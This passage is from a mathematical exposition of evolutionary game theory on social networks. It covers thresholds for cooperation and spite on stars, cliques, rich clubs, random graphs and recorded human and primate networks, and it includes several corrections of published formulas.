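for s < 1. At s = 0.1 the threshold is −1.22, and at s = 0.01 it is −1.02. Larger populations can come just as close. If we attach any number of other people to one of the two by ties that are very weak compared with s, the meeting-time averages, and so the threshold, barely change.

Without self-ties, the same algebra gives a stricter limit on spite. Let M be the largest stationary weight of any individual, and let λ = M/(1 − M). Then

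λt_2 + (t_3 − t_1) = Σ_i π_i τ_i [p_i + λ − 2(1 + λ)π_i],

and each bracket is at least (1 − 2π_i)[λ − (1 + λ)π_i]/(1 − π_i), which is never negative because π_i ≤ M. Hence 1/b* ≥ −M/(1 − M), so a negative threshold satisfies

|b*| ≥ 1/M − 1.

If everyone has the same total weight, M is 1/N and the limit is N − 1. The complete network attains this limit, so no other equal-weight network of the same size can make spite easier. If nobody has more than 1% of the total weight, spite needs a harm of at least 99 times its cost. A threshold near −1 would require someone with nearly half of the total weight. That isn't sufficient, because a star never favours spite even though its centre has exactly half.

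### Other games: the structure coefficient

The structure coefficient σ from the previous section carries the same information as 1/b*:

σ = (1 + 1/b*)/(1 − 1/b*).

In the condition σa_AA + a_AB > a_BA + σa_BB, σ measures how much payoffs between individuals of the same type count relative to payoffs between different types. It rises from 0 to infinity as 1/b* rises from −1 to 1, and equals 1 when 1/b* is zero. Tarnita and colleagues conclude that a structure with σ > 1 can favour cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and one with σ < 1 can favour spite. For the complete network, σ = (N − 2)/N, which is below 1 because individuals don't interact with themselves, so each meets its own type slightly less often than the other type does.

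We can apply this to the hunters and gatherers of the previous section, where two hunters earn 5 each and a lone hunter earns 0. If gatherers earn 2, hunting does better than gathering when 5σ > 2 + 2σ, or σ > 2/3. If gatherers earn 3, the condition is 5σ > 3 + 3σ, or σ > 3/2.

| Network | σ | Hunting does better if gatherers earn 2 | Hunting does better if gatherers earn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.67 | yes | yes |
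| Star | 1 | yes | no |
| Ring | 1 | yes | no |
| Triangle with a fourth person | 0.74 | yes | no |
| Complete, one tie missing | 0.60 | no | no |
| Complete | 0.50 | no | no |

In the triangle with a fourth person, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation in the donation game, but selection still favours hunting when gatherers earn 2.

When gatherers earn 3, hunting is *Pareto-efficient*, since everyone is better off if all hunt than if all gather. But gathering is *risk-dominant*, since against an opponent who is equally likely to do either, gathering earns 3 and hunting earns 2.5 on average. The line of four favours hunting here, which illustrates Tarnita and colleagues' point that a structure with σ > 1 can favour the efficient choice over the risk-dominant one.

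A very large threshold, positive or negative, means that σ is close to 1. If b* = 500, σ is 1.004, and if b* = −500, it is 0.996, the same as in a complete network of 501 people. Selection then works almost as it does in a very large population where everyone meets everyone. Allen and colleagues therefore warn against reading a large b* as proof that cooperation is never favoured. At σ = 1, selection does not favour cooperation in the donation game, but it does favour hunting when gatherers earn 2.

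### Rich clubs

The complete network with one tie missing is also the smallest *rich club* with at least two core members and two peripheral members. In the rich clubs that Fotouhi and colleagues analyse, core members have ties to everyone, and peripheral members have ties only to the core. They relate this shape to oligarchies and mention networks of company directors as an example of a dense core with a sparse periphery.

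With a single core member, a rich club is a star and 1/b* is zero. With two or more, Fotouhi and colleagues find that the threshold is always negative. Solving the meeting-time equations for ten people gives these values:

| Core members | b* | 1/b* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (star) | infinite | 0 |
| 2 | −15.9 | −0.063 |
| 3 | −12.8 | −0.078 |
| 5 | −10.7 | −0.094 |
| 8 | −9.2 | −0.109 |
| 10 (complete) | −9 | −0.111 |

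The largest step is from one core member to two. When a peripheral member dies, the core members compete for the place, but only if there are at least two of them. Each core member has ties to everyone but itself, so a cooperator in the core helps all its core rivals and gets no help from itself. It earns c + b/(N − 1) less than a defector in the core, the same gap as on a complete network. When a core member dies, peripheral members compete too. Any two of them have the same neighbours, so their payoffs can differ only by the cost, as on a star.

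If the core has m members and the population is much larger, Fotouhi and colleagues' approximation is

b* ≈ −(2N/3)(2m − 1)/(m − 1).

With two core members, the threshold is about −2N, so spite requires a ratio h/c about twice as large as on a complete network of the same size. For a core that is large but still a small part of the population, the threshold is about −4N/3. In both cases 1/b* tends to zero as the periphery grows, and a large rich club behaves much like a large population where everyone meets everyone.

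The paper's exact formula for b* on a rich club contains a misprint. With two core and two peripheral members, the printed formula gives −0.44, which violates the bound on b*. Multiplying the numerator by (N − 1)² gives −747/187, which matches the value above. The corrected formula also gives the right value, −5.98, for two core and three peripheral members.

### Every network of up to seven people

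The previous section gave the number of infinite thresholds among the small networks that Allen and colleagues examined. The table also gives the numbers of positive and negative thresholds, for all 994 connected networks of three to seven people with equal ties. Networks that differ only in who holds which position count as one network.

| People | Networks | Positive b* | Negative b* | Infinite b* |
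|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| 6 | 112 | 43 | 65 | 4 |
| 7 | 853 | 400 | 450 | 3 |

The share of networks that can favour cooperation rises from zero at three people to 47% at seven, while infinite thresholds become rare. Negative thresholds are the most common kind at every size from four to seven, probably in part because most possible networks are dense. A typical network of seven people has about half of all possible ties, so people have slightly more than three neighbours on average. In regular networks, the threshold changes sign when each person's number of neighbours is half the population, which is 3.5 for seven people.

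In each of these networks with a positive threshold, b* is greater than the average number of neighbours, but neither that average nor the full list of degrees determines b*. For example, two five-person networks, a ring of four with a fifth person attached and a triangle with a tail of two people, both have degrees 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1. Solving the meeting-time equations gives b* = 9.60 for the ring and 10.02 for the triangle.

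The triangle with a tail of one person, the network from the start of this section, has a threshold of −6.80. Attaching one more person to the end of the tail changes the threshold to 10.02, although the triangle is still there. The inverse 1/b* rises from −0.15 to 0.10.

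## Joining stars or cliques: how a few ties make cooperation possible

A single star never favours cooperation, but two large stars joined by one tie between their centres, or *hubs*, have a threshold of only about 2.5. Allen and colleagues call small changes like this *graph surgery*. Two joined stars form a tree that isn't a star, so the inequality for bipartite networks guarantees a positive, finite threshold. Its value depends on what is joined and where.

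### One tie between two hubs

If each star has n leaves, the meeting-time equations give

b* = (n + 1)²(10n² + 17n + 5) / [n(4n³ + 12n² + 11n + 5)].

When each star has one leaf, the network is the line of four people, and the formula gives 4 × 32/32 = 4, as before. The threshold is 3.32 with two leaves each, 2.67 with ten and 2.52 with a hundred, and it tends to 5/2 as the number of leaves grows.

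The table compares a single star with two joined stars when the number of leaves is very large.

| | One star | Two joined stars |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total weight held by hubs | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Return probability of a hub | 1 | 1 |
| Return probability of a leaf | 0 | 0 |
| Remeeting time of a hub | 4 | 8 |
| Remeeting time of a leaf | 4 | 6 |
| Σ_i π_i τ_i | 4 | 7 |
| Σ_i π_i τ_i p_i | 2 | 4 |
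| b* | infinite | (7 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 5/2 |

The new tie hardly affects the return probabilities, because a walker who leaves a hub still almost always goes to a leaf and comes straight back. What changes is the remeeting time. Each hub now has a quarter of the total weight, and the leaves contribute almost nothing to the identity Σ_i π_i² τ_i = 1, so 2 × (1/16) × τ = 1 and each hub's remeeting time is 8. The sum in the denominator, which was exactly 2 on a single star, doubles to 4. (The hub's remeeting time in Allen and colleagues' appendix has a misprint and tends to 4, but their formula for b* is correct.)

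A rarely used tie can have such a large effect because walkers it separates take a long time to meet. When two walkers are on the same star and one leaves the hub, it crosses to the other star with probability only 1/(n + 1). But if it does cross, the two walkers need about 2n more moves to meet. Multiplying this probability by the extra moves gives a constant, so the tie adds 2 to the remeeting time of a leaf and 4 to that of a hub, however large the stars are.

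In the evolutionary process, a separation of this kind means that everyone on one star cooperates and everyone on the other defects. If the defecting hub dies, its leaves, who earn nothing, compete to replace it with the cooperating hub, who earns almost b − c. If the cooperating hub dies, its leaves earn b − c each and the defecting hub earns only b/(n + 1). Cooperators therefore lead by nearly b − c whenever payoffs affect the outcome, which gives them an advantage if b > c.

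Over the whole history, standoffs contribute 2(b − c) to the left side of the condition −ct_2 + b(t_3 − t_1) > 0. The rounds in which a single star contains both types contribute −3c, since the benefit makes no difference in them, just as on a star by itself. The total is 2b − 5c, which is positive if b/c > 5/2.

### Unequal stars and other places for the tie

If one star has α times as many leaves as the other and both are large, the threshold is

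b* = (8 + α + 1/α)/4.

The critical benefit-to-cost ratio is lowest for equal stars and rises slowly at first, to 2.63 at α = 2 and 4.53 at α = 10, then reaches 27 at α = 100. In the extreme case, the second star is one person attached to a leaf of the first. Fotouhi and colleagues show that the threshold for a first star with n leaves is then about 0.38n + 2.36, or about 41 when n = 100. If every leaf has one such person attached, the threshold falls to 28/11, or about 2.55.

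The tie can also join a hub to a leaf of the other star, or a leaf to a leaf. The leaves at the ends of the tie then act as *brokers*, intermediaries on the path between the hubs. With one broker, the threshold tends to 3, and with two it tends to 14/5. For r brokers between equal stars, Fotouhi and colleagues' formula is

b* = (10 + 2r)/(r + 3), for r of at least 1.

The two values come from adding the brokers to the sums in the table. A broker has a stationary weight of only about 1/(2n), but its remeeting time is about 2n, because two walkers that start there often end up on different stars. The product is 1, so each broker adds 1 to Σ_i π_i τ_i. A single broker has only hubs as neighbours, and a walker at a hub rarely steps to the broker, so the broker's return probability is close to zero. The threshold is (8 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 3. With two brokers, each has the other as a neighbour, so the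 return probability is 1/4 and the threshold is (9 − 2)/(4.5 − 2) = 14/5.

Published values for these cases are inconsistent. In the figure caption of both the preprint and the *Nature* article, Allen and colleagues give 3 for stars joined leaf to leaf, but in their appendix they derive 14/5 for that case and 3 for hub to leaf, which agrees with the calculation above. A summary table in Fotouhi and colleagues' supplement lists 5/2 for hub to leaf and 3 for leaf to leaf, but their derivations give 5/2 for hub to hub and 3 for hub to leaf.

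### Many stars and thresholds below the average degree

Suppose that m large stars of equal size have ties between their hubs. The limit is

b* = (3m − 1)/(2m − 2).

Allen and colleagues derived the formula for hubs that all have ties to each other, and Fotouhi and colleagues for hubs in a ring. It holds for any pattern of ties that connects all the hubs, as long as the leaves greatly outnumber the hubs. Each hub has 1/(2m) of the total weight, so by the identity the hubs' remeeting times average 4m. Their return probabilities are 1, so the sum in the denominator of b* is 2m. As with two stars, the ties between hubs add twice as much to a hub's remeeting time as to a leaf's. They raise the hubs' average from 4 to 4m, so they raise the leaves' average from 4 to 2m + 2. Hubs and leaves each have half the total weight, so Σ_i π_i τ_i = 3m + 1. Subtracting 2 from each sum gives the numerator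 and denominator of the formula.

The threshold is 2 for three stars, 1.83 for four and 1.61 for ten, and it approaches 3/2 as more are added. The average number of neighbours on all these networks is close to 2, because almost everyone is a leaf with one neighbour and each hub has about as many neighbours as it has leaves. With four or more stars, the threshold is therefore below this average. Fotouhi and colleagues call such networks *super-promoters* of cooperation and describe them as rare.

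On large networks the threshold is b* = 1/p̄, where p̄ is the average return probability, with each node weighted by its stationary weight times its remeeting time. Hubs have a return probability of 1 and leaves one of nearly 0, and each group has half of the stationary weight. If remeeting times were equal, p̄ would be 1/2 and the threshold 2, the same as the average degree. But with many stars the hubs' remeeting times are twice as long as the leaves', so the hubs count for two thirds of the average. This makes p̄ = 2/3 and b* = 3/2.

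The threshold also depends on whether the person connecting the hubs has leaves. If m hubs are joined only through a central person with no leaves, that person is a broker with a low return probability, and the threshold tends to 2 + 1/(m − 1). If the central person also has many leaves and there are many hubs, the threshold falls towards 3/2.

Fotouhi and colleagues tested their formulas with a million simulation runs per point, at δ = 0.01 and c = 1, for benefits from 10% below the predicted threshold to 10% above it. For a ring of five stars with 20 leaves each, the predicted threshold is 1.84, and the simulated fixation probability crossed 1/N close to that value. Agreement was similar for the other joined networks they simulated.

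### Ties between the leaves of one star

Surgery can also work within a single star. Linking the leaves in pairs turns it into what Allen and colleagues call a *ceiling fan*, a set of triangles that share one corner. For an even number n of leaves,

b* = 4(6n − 7)/(3n − 16).

With two leaves, the network is a triangle and the threshold is −2. With four leaves the threshold is −17, so the added ties make spite possible but not cooperation. It is 58 with six leaves and 15.1 with ten, and it approaches 8 as the number of leaves grows.

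The hub now has a third of the total weight and a return probability of 1/2. Each leaf spends half its time with its partner, who returns the choice half the time, so its return probability tends to 1/4. The remeeting times tend to 9 for the hub and 7.5 for a leaf, which gives

b* → (3 + 5 − 2)/(1.5 + 1.25 − 2) = 6/0.75 = 8.

If the leaves instead form a ring around the hub, with each leaf tied to its two neighbours, the limit is slightly lower, (429 + 90√5)/82 ≈ 7.69. Both limits are far above the 2.5 achieved by joining two stars with a single tie, even though pairing the leaves adds one tie per pair and the ring adds one per leaf.

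### Joining cliques

A *clique* is a group that forms a complete network, so on its own it favours spite. Fotouhi and colleagues joined two cliques of n people by a tie between one member of each, whom they call gate nodes. They found

b* = n² − 2n³(n − 2)/[n(n + 1)(n³ + 2n − 1) − 2],

which is very close to n². With n = 2 this is again the line of four, and b* = 4. Two triangles have a threshold of 8.86, two cliques of ten have one of 99.9, and two cliques of a hundred have one of almost exactly 10,000.

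To see where n² comes from, suppose that the ties between cliques are very weak. Everyone then has a return probability of almost exactly 1/(n − 1), and the remeeting times average nearly the size of the whole population. The threshold is therefore the one for a regular network in which everyone has n − 1 neighbours in a population of Ln, where L is the number of cliques:

b* = (n − 1)(Ln − 2)/[(L − 2)n + 2].

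Allen and colleagues derived the same expression for islands with rare migration, and they conjecture that no other choice of island sizes and migration rates gives a lower positive threshold. A positive threshold requires that people have ties to less than half the population. When two cliques are joined, each person has ties to just under half the population, so the denominator is barely positive and the threshold is (n − 1)². With three or more cliques, each person has ties to well under half the population.

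| Number of groups joined | Stars with many leaves | Cliques of ten, very weak ties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | −9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 81 |
| 3 | 2 | 21 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 1.61 | 10.8 |
| without limit | 1.5 | 9 |

Fotouhi and colleagues find that when L large cliques of n nodes each form a ring, with ordinary ties between neighbouring gate nodes, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is nL/(L − 2). The same formula holds when all L cliques are instead tied to one central broker. In their simulated ring of four cliques of 20 nodes, the critical ratio is 35.9.

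### Why cliques gain less than stars

Standoffs between groups help cooperators as much on cliques as on stars. When a gate node of the defecting clique dies, the other members of its clique earn nothing, while the neighbouring cooperating gate node earns almost b − c. For L large groups of either kind, standoffs add 2(L − 1)(b − c) to the condition for cooperation.

Stars and cliques have different critical ratios because of what happens while a group contains both cooperators and defectors. During that time, the benefit has no effect on the outcome in a star, but in a clique each cooperator helps all its rivals. Over the whole history, this lowers the total effect of the benefit by about Lb, from (2L − 2)b for L stars to (L − 2)b for L cliques, which is zero for two large cliques. The cost also has a larger effect in cliques, because a clique of n people takes much longer than a star to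 settle on one type. The total effect of the cost is about −Lnc for L cliques and −(3L − 1)c for L stars. Dividing the size of the coefficient of c by the coefficient of b gives the critical benefit-to-cost ratio, which is nL/(L − 2) for cliques and (3L − 1)/(2L − 2) for stars.

A chain of brokers helps two cliques more than a direct tie does. For large cliques of n nodes, one broker between the gate nodes lowers the threshold from n² to about (2/5)n², and two brokers lower it to about 4n. With cliques of 100, these thresholds are about 10,000, 4,030 and 360. As with stars, a broker's small weight and long remeeting time multiply to about 1, so its contribution to the sum in the denominator of b* is roughly its return probability. A single broker has only gate nodes as neighbours, so its return probability is 1/n and its contribution vanishes as the cliques grow. Two brokers are each other's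 neighbours, so each has a return probability of at least 1/4 at any clique size. Together they raise the sum to about 2.5, which makes the denominator about 0.5. The numerator is about 2n, so the threshold is about 4n. For r brokers, where r is at least 2 but much smaller than n, the threshold is 4n/(r − 1).

A single broker can also give a low threshold if it has neighbours of its own. If ℓ leaves are attached to the broker, the threshold for large cliques is n(ℓ + 2)(ℓ + 5)/[ℓ(ℓ + 3)], which approaches n as ℓ grows. For two cliques of ten, four leaves lower the threshold from 43.9 to about 13.2.

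All of these thresholds still grow with the size of the cliques. Fotouhi and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a way to join cliques that keeps the threshold constant, as joining stars does. Joining cliques by a very long chain lowers the threshold to 2, but then most of the population is on the chain and the cliques hardly matter.

### Cliques of different sizes

The result for two cliques depends on their having nearly the same size. For two islands of total size N whose sizes differ by D, with very weak ties between them, Allen and colleagues give

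b* = [N²(N − 2)³ + N(N² − 7N + 8)D² + (2N − 3)D⁴] / [4N(N − 2)(N − D²)].

The denominator is positive only if D² < N. For 100 people, the threshold is 2,401 with two islands of 50 and 6,712 with islands of 54 and 46. It becomes infinite at 55 and 45. At 60 and 40 it is −835, so selection can favour spite but not cooperation once the two groups are joined.

This formula is for weak ties between all pairs of nodes in different cliques, but a single weak tie between two gate nodes gives the same threshold. The members of each clique are interchangeable apart from the gate node, so only the average rate at which ancestry crosses between the cliques matters. The larger clique holds a disproportionate share of the total weight (69% for the clique of 60), so the network behaves more like a single clique.

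Stars are much less sensitive to unequal sizes, since their threshold stays positive at any size ratio. Three or more equal cliques are also safer than two, because the denominator of b* is then well above zero.

### Bipartite networks and rich clubs

Complete bipartite networks, like stars, have an infinite threshold on their own, but joining two copies with one tie makes it finite. Fotouhi and colleagues found that when each copy has n people on each side, the threshold is 2n − 1 + 3/n for large n. The first two terms equal the threshold of a regular network of 4n people with n neighbours each, (4n − 2)/(4n/n − 2) = 2n − 1. With ten people on each side, the formula gives 19.3.

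If one side has only a few members, k, and the other is very large, a tie between the small sides of two such networks gives

b* → 4k − 3/2.

With k = 1, the networks are stars and the limit is 5/2. If their peripheries are large, two rich clubs with k core members each have the same limit as the bipartite networks. Unlike the bipartite networks, rich clubs have ties between core members, but these make little difference because core members spend almost all their time with the periphery.

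The threshold depends on the size of the core and not on the size of the periphery. It is 6.5 for rich clubs with two core members each and 18.5 for those with five. For two clubs with five core and 50 peripheral members each, it is 19.7. Fotouhi and colleagues compare such networks to companies whose boards share directors.

### Random networks

Real groups are less regular than stars and cliques, so Fotouhi and colleagues repeated the experiment on random networks. They generated ten networks of 40 people in which every possible tie exists with the same probability, choosing ones with a negative or very high threshold. They then paired each network with every other network and with a copy of itself, which gave 55 pairs. One tie can join each pair in 40 × 40 = 1,600 ways. For each pair, they computed the threshold for all 1,600 ways and took the median, then did the same with a broker between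 the two gate nodes.

In most cases the joined network was much better for cooperation than its parts. The network with b* = −50 was the hardest to improve. The formula for regular networks explains most of this pattern. Joining two equal groups by a very weak tie doubles the population while everyone keeps nearly the same number of neighbours, and this alone can turn a negative threshold into a positive one. For example, a network of 40 people with 32 neighbours each has a threshold of −50.7, but two such networks joined together have a threshold of about 156. With 25 neighbours each, the threshold changes from −95 to 65. Very dense groups are so close to cliques that the threshold is still high after they are joined.

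They also joined four random networks with different densities. Three favoured spite on their own, and the fourth had a threshold of about 43. They tied members of different networks with probability 0.01, and the combined network had a threshold of about 14. Joining networks in which the number of neighbours varies widely, as it does in many social networks, gave similar improvements. Joining through a broker usually worked better than joining directly, as it did for cliques but not for large stars.

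The two networks in each pair tested were the same size. This is the most favourable case for two dense groups, because the threshold of two joined cliques can stay negative if their sizes differ by more than about √N.

### Friendship networks

Fotouhi and colleagues worked in the opposite direction with four recorded friendship networks. They used a standard algorithm to divide each network into communities, then calculated b* for the whole network and for each community on its own.

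| Network | People | b* of the separate communities | b* of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade pupils | 24 | −11, −39 | 41 |
| Fifth-grade pupils | 22 | −23, −47 | 19 |
| High-school pupils, two communities | 37 | 10, 18 | 7.9 |
| High-school pupils, three communities | 37 | 10, −9, −151 | 7.9 |
| Karate club | 34 | 14.5, 11.5 | 7.5 |

In every case, the whole network is better for cooperation than any of its communities. This is good evidence that the effect doesn't require artificial networks. But the algorithm looks for parts with many ties inside them and few between them, so each part alone is a smaller, denser population, which tends to be worse for cooperation anyway. The sample is also small, and it excludes a third-grade class in which the algorithm found no communities because most of the children were friends with most of the others.

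The table gives the model's predictions for people with these friendships, not observations of cooperation. In the fourth-grade class, the benefit of helping would have to be 41 times its cost before selection favoured it.

### Is more connection better?

Fotouhi and colleagues conclude that their results give hope that growing worldwide connectivity can promote global cooperation "if managed properly". In Scientific American's *How Can We Promote Cooperation in an Uncooperative Society?*, a member of the team calls sparse connections between disparate groups the key to cultivating cooperation. Harvard Gazette's *Building bridges can foster cooperation between uncooperative groups* (2018) presents the work as evidence that even communities whose structure favours spite may be able to recover.

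The mathematics supports the part about sparse connections, but it doesn't support the idea that more connection is better in general. Take two equal groups with N people in total, ties of weight 1 within each group and ties of weight ε between every pair in different groups. Everyone divides their time in the same way, so the formula with the Simpson degree applies and simplifies to

b* = (N − 2 + εN)² / [4(1 − εN)].

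(Allen and colleagues' printed formula for any number of equal islands has a misprint. At ε = 1, where the islands merge into one complete network, it doesn't give −(N − 1).)

For two groups of ten, the threshold is 81 when ε is close to zero, 104 at ε = 0.01 and 442 at ε = 0.04. It is infinite at ε = 0.05 and −100 at ε = 0.1. Cooperation is possible only if ε < 1/N, so the total weight of a person's ties to the other group must be less than half the weight of one tie within their own group. Stronger ties between the groups bring back the disadvantage of a single clique.

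Fotouhi and colleagues found the same tendency in random networks with two to four communities of 100 people. The threshold rose as they increased the density of ties between communities, and they say that adding too many is not beneficial. In simulations of a Prisoner's Dilemma on groups with regular, random or very uneven structures, Jiang and Perc (2013) found that cooperation spreads best between groups when an intermediate share of links connects them. Adding ties between groups could therefore help cooperation when the groups are almost isolated and harm it when they already have many ties between them.

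Even when b/c is well above the threshold, selection may favour cooperation only slightly. Two stars with 50 leaves each have a threshold of about 2.5. With b/c at twice that value (b = 5, c = 1) and δ = 0.01, a lone cooperator takes over with a probability of about 1.005%, compared with 0.980% without selection. Two cliques of 100 people need a benefit more than 10,000 times the cost, which is hard to imagine and makes the theory difficult to apply, since weak selection requires δb to be small.

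The process can also be very slow. Suppose one of two cliques of 100 cooperates and the other defects. A change begins when a gate node dies, which happens in one round out of 100. The gate node on the other side fills the vacancy with probability about 1/100, and the newcomer's type takes over the clique with probability about 1/100. The cliques therefore stay divided for about a million rounds, in which each person dies or reconsiders about 5,000 times. Two stars with 100 leaves each stay divided for about 20,000 rounds, or 100 times per person, because a newcomer at a hub takes over its star about half the time.

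Brokers also make it harder to apply the model to human societies. In the model, everyone plays with all their neighbours and nobody can refuse. Fotouhi and colleagues point out that where people can exclude some neighbours, a broker has power over those who depend on it, and that their model does not cover such cases. For example, a person who is the only link between two groups could charge for passing on help or favour one side.

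## Large random networks and measured social networks

Unlike stars and cliques, most populations are not highly symmetric. To see what is typical, Allen and colleagues computed b* for 1.3 million random networks with ties of equal weight, generated with ten computer models. The Erdős–Rényi model gives every possible tie the same probability. Other models add shortcuts to a ring, let newcomers connect mostly to people who already have many ties, or link several islands. Each network started with 100 to 150 people, and if it was in separate pieces, they kept only the largest.

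The threshold was positive on 71% of the networks and negative on 29%. Every positive threshold was higher than the network's average number of ties per node, k̄. As k̄ rose, cooperation became harder and eventually impossible, but networks with the same k̄ could have very different thresholds.

The 71% depends on the mixture of models. In the 100,000 Erdős–Rényi networks, the probability of a tie could be anything from 0 to 1, so in about half of them people have ties to more than half the population, which makes the threshold negative. But this explains only about 50,000 of the 377,000 negative thresholds. Even if every Erdős–Rényi and island network had a negative threshold, the other 77,000 would come from models that give people no more than about 20 ties on average, so sparse networks can also have negative thresholds.

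A second survey covered 40,000 networks of 300 to 1,000 people from four of the models, with sparser settings, such as a tie probability below 1/4 in the Erdős–Rényi model. Cooperation again became harder as k̄ rose, but the difficulty varied widely among networks with similar k̄. Separately, Allen and colleagues found that b* seems to approach k̄ on large Erdős–Rényi networks. On scale-free networks, where a few people have very many ties, b* was slightly higher than k̄, and the gap widened as ties became more unevenly distributed.

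### What the list of degrees can predict

There is a simple reason why b* is often close to k̄. Let k_i be the number of ties of person i. If all ties have equal weight, π_i = k_i/(Nk̄), and p_i is the average of 1/k_j over i's neighbours j. Therefore

π_i p_i = (1/(Nk̄)) Σ_j 1/k_j,

where the sum runs over i's neighbours. When we add this up over everyone, each person j appears k_j times and contributes 1 in total, so Σ_i π_i p_i = 1/k̄ on every network with equal ties.

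Now suppose that all remeeting times were equal. The identity Σ_i π_i² τ_i = 1 would make each of them

N_e = 1/Σ_i π_i² = N k̄²/(average of k_i²),

and the threshold would be

b* ≈ (N_e − 2)/(N_e/k̄ − 2).

This estimate is the formula for regular networks with k̄ in place of k and an effective population size N_e in place of N. N_e equals N if everyone has the same number of ties and is smaller otherwise. The estimate is positive only if N_e > 2k̄, in which case it is always higher than k̄.

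A rich club of 100 people with three core members has k̄ = 5.88 but an N_e of only 11.4, and its b* is −163. A regular network of 100 people with six ties each has a b* of 6.7.

| Network | Estimate from degrees | b* |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle with a fourth person | −7.0 | −6.80 |
| Ring of four with a fifth person | 9.33 | 9.60 |
| Triangle with a tail of two people | 9.33 | 10.02 |
| Two cliques of ten, joined by one tie | 92 | 99.9 |
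| Rich club, 3 core members among 100 | −163 | −163 |
| Two large stars, hubs joined | 3 | 2.5 |
| Ten large stars, hubs joined | 2.11 | 1.61 |

The estimate fails when remeeting times vary widely between nodes. The hubs of joined stars have both high return probabilities and long remeeting times, so b* can fall below k̄. None of the random networks in the survey had this property.

The number of ties that a person's neighbours have is no better a guide. In 2011 Tomohiko Konno proposed that cooperation succeeds if b/c exceeds the expected degree of a random neighbour of a random person. Allen and colleagues found this rule reasonable for many of their networks, but with substantial variation. The rule fails badly on two stars with 100 leaves each, linked by a tie between their hubs. Nearly everyone is a leaf whose only neighbour has 101 ties, so the expected degree is 100, but b* is 2.52.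 Return probabilities depend on the average of 1/degree over a person's neighbours, which gives the most weight to neighbours with few ties.

Even the full list of degrees does not determine b*, because it does not record who is tied to whom, as the two five-person networks in the table show. For example, two large stars of about equal size can be joined in two ways that give the same list of degrees. If a person with two ties connects the hubs, the threshold tends to 3 as the stars grow. If the hubs are tied directly and that person instead links one hub to an extra leaf, the threshold tends to 5/2. The smallest two trees with the same degrees but different thresholds have six people, with degrees 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Their thresholds are 3.11 and 3.02, while the estimate from degrees is 3 for both.

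### Testing the formula by simulation

The formula for b* is exact only in the limit of weak selection, but it also predicted the results well when Allen and colleagues simulated four irregular networks of 100 people at δ = 0.025 and c = 1, where cooperating lowers a person's reproductive rate by 2.5% of the baseline. They ran half a million trials and counted the takeovers that happened within 400,000 rounds. This cutoff is generous, since a neutral mutant that takes over a complete network of 100 people needs about 10,000 rounds. They compared the predicted b* with the benefit at which the frequency of takeover passed 1/N.

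If each value of b had half a million trials, this is a fairly sharp test, because the random error in the frequency of takeover is about 1.4% of 1/N. On a regular network of 100 people with six ties each, raising b by 1 raises the frequency by 18% of 1/N, so the simulations could locate the threshold of 6.7 to within about 0.1. The agreement is also better than the figure of 2.5% suggests, because at b = 7 a person whose neighbours all cooperate gains 17.5% in reproductive rate, which is not small.

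### Human networks, and what counts as a tie

Allen and colleagues also calculated thresholds for three large human networks. The first is the Framingham network as of 1971, which links family members, self-reported friends and co-workers in a long-running heart study. The second is a sample of Facebook friendships, and the third links physicists who coauthored papers on general relativity and quantum cosmology.

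| Network | People | Average ties | b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham | 5,253 | 6.5 | 7.96 |
| Facebook | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 |
| Co-authorship | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

All three thresholds are slightly above the average number of ties, as in the random networks. The Facebook network counts many more relationships than the Framingham one, including weak ones, and gives them all the same weight. Its threshold is about six times as high, but this doesn't mean that people are less cooperative on Facebook. Allen and colleagues stress that a threshold applies to a specific behaviour and depends on what the links mean.

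How ties are defined affects whether the animal networks of Allen and colleagues can favour cooperation. They built two versions from data on Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses. The first links all animals that had been together at least once, which makes it so dense that it behaves like a population where everyone meets everyone. The second gives a tie of weight 1 to animals that associated more often than chance would predict, and a tie of very small weight to all other pairs. This second version can favour cooperation.

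A hypothetical herd of 30 animals shows how the threshold moves between these extremes. Every pair has been together at least once, and each animal has four preferred companions, with ties of weight 1. If each animal's other 25 ties have weight ε, the formula with the Simpson degree applies.

| Weight ε of occasional associations | b* |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 5.1 |
| 0.01 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 27.5 |
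| 0.2 | −189 |
| 1 | −29 |

The animals' behaviour is the same in every row. But a researcher who weights occasional meetings at a tenth of a close association would conclude that cooperation can evolve if the benefit is large enough, while one who weights them at a fifth would conclude that it can't.

### Primates

MacLaren, Meng and colleagues (2024) applied the formula to many primate species in *Cooperation and the social brain hypothesis in primate social networks*. The social brain hypothesis holds that primate species with larger brains have more complex social lives. MacLaren and colleagues asked whether these species also form networks with lower thresholds for cooperation.

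They took 67 primate networks based on grooming or physical contact from a public collection of animal social networks. They left out networks based on mating or dominance, which may have little to do with cooperation, and on proximity, since animals may be close together only because they want the same food. They then dropped 13 networks with negative thresholds and one made up of two unconnected pairs. The remaining 53 networks covered 17 species, and for species with several networks they used the median. The table gives eight of these species. The neocortex ratio is the size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, divided by the size of the rest of the brain.

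| Species | Group size | Neocortex ratio | b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaque | 10.5 | 2.60 | 2.18 |
| Barbary macaque | 8 | 2.37 | 3.08 |
| Yellow baboon | 11 | 2.68 | 4.30 |
| Bonobo | 19 | 3.22 | 5.04 |
| Rhesus macaque | 78 | 2.60 | 8.10 |
| Chimpanzee | 24 | 3.22 | 11.42 |
| Tonkean macaque | 25 | 2.60 | 24.12 |
| Campbell's monkey | 15 | 2.21 | 34.46 |

The measured network of eight Barbary macaques shows the effect of weights. Every animal had contact with every other, so the threshold would be −7 if all weights were equal. With each pair weighted by how much contact they had, it is 3.08.

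MacLaren and colleagues fitted 96 regression models for the threshold b*, one for each allowed combination of seven variables, and compared them using a measure that penalises extra variables. The two best models each contained a measure of brain size, the average number of ties and a weighted measure of clustering (how often an animal's partners are also partners of each other). In one model, a neocortex ratio higher by 0.5 goes with a threshold about 34% lower, and in the other, doubling the brain mass goes with a threshold about 30% lower. An additional tie per animal goes with a threshold about 15% higher. Neither model included group size.

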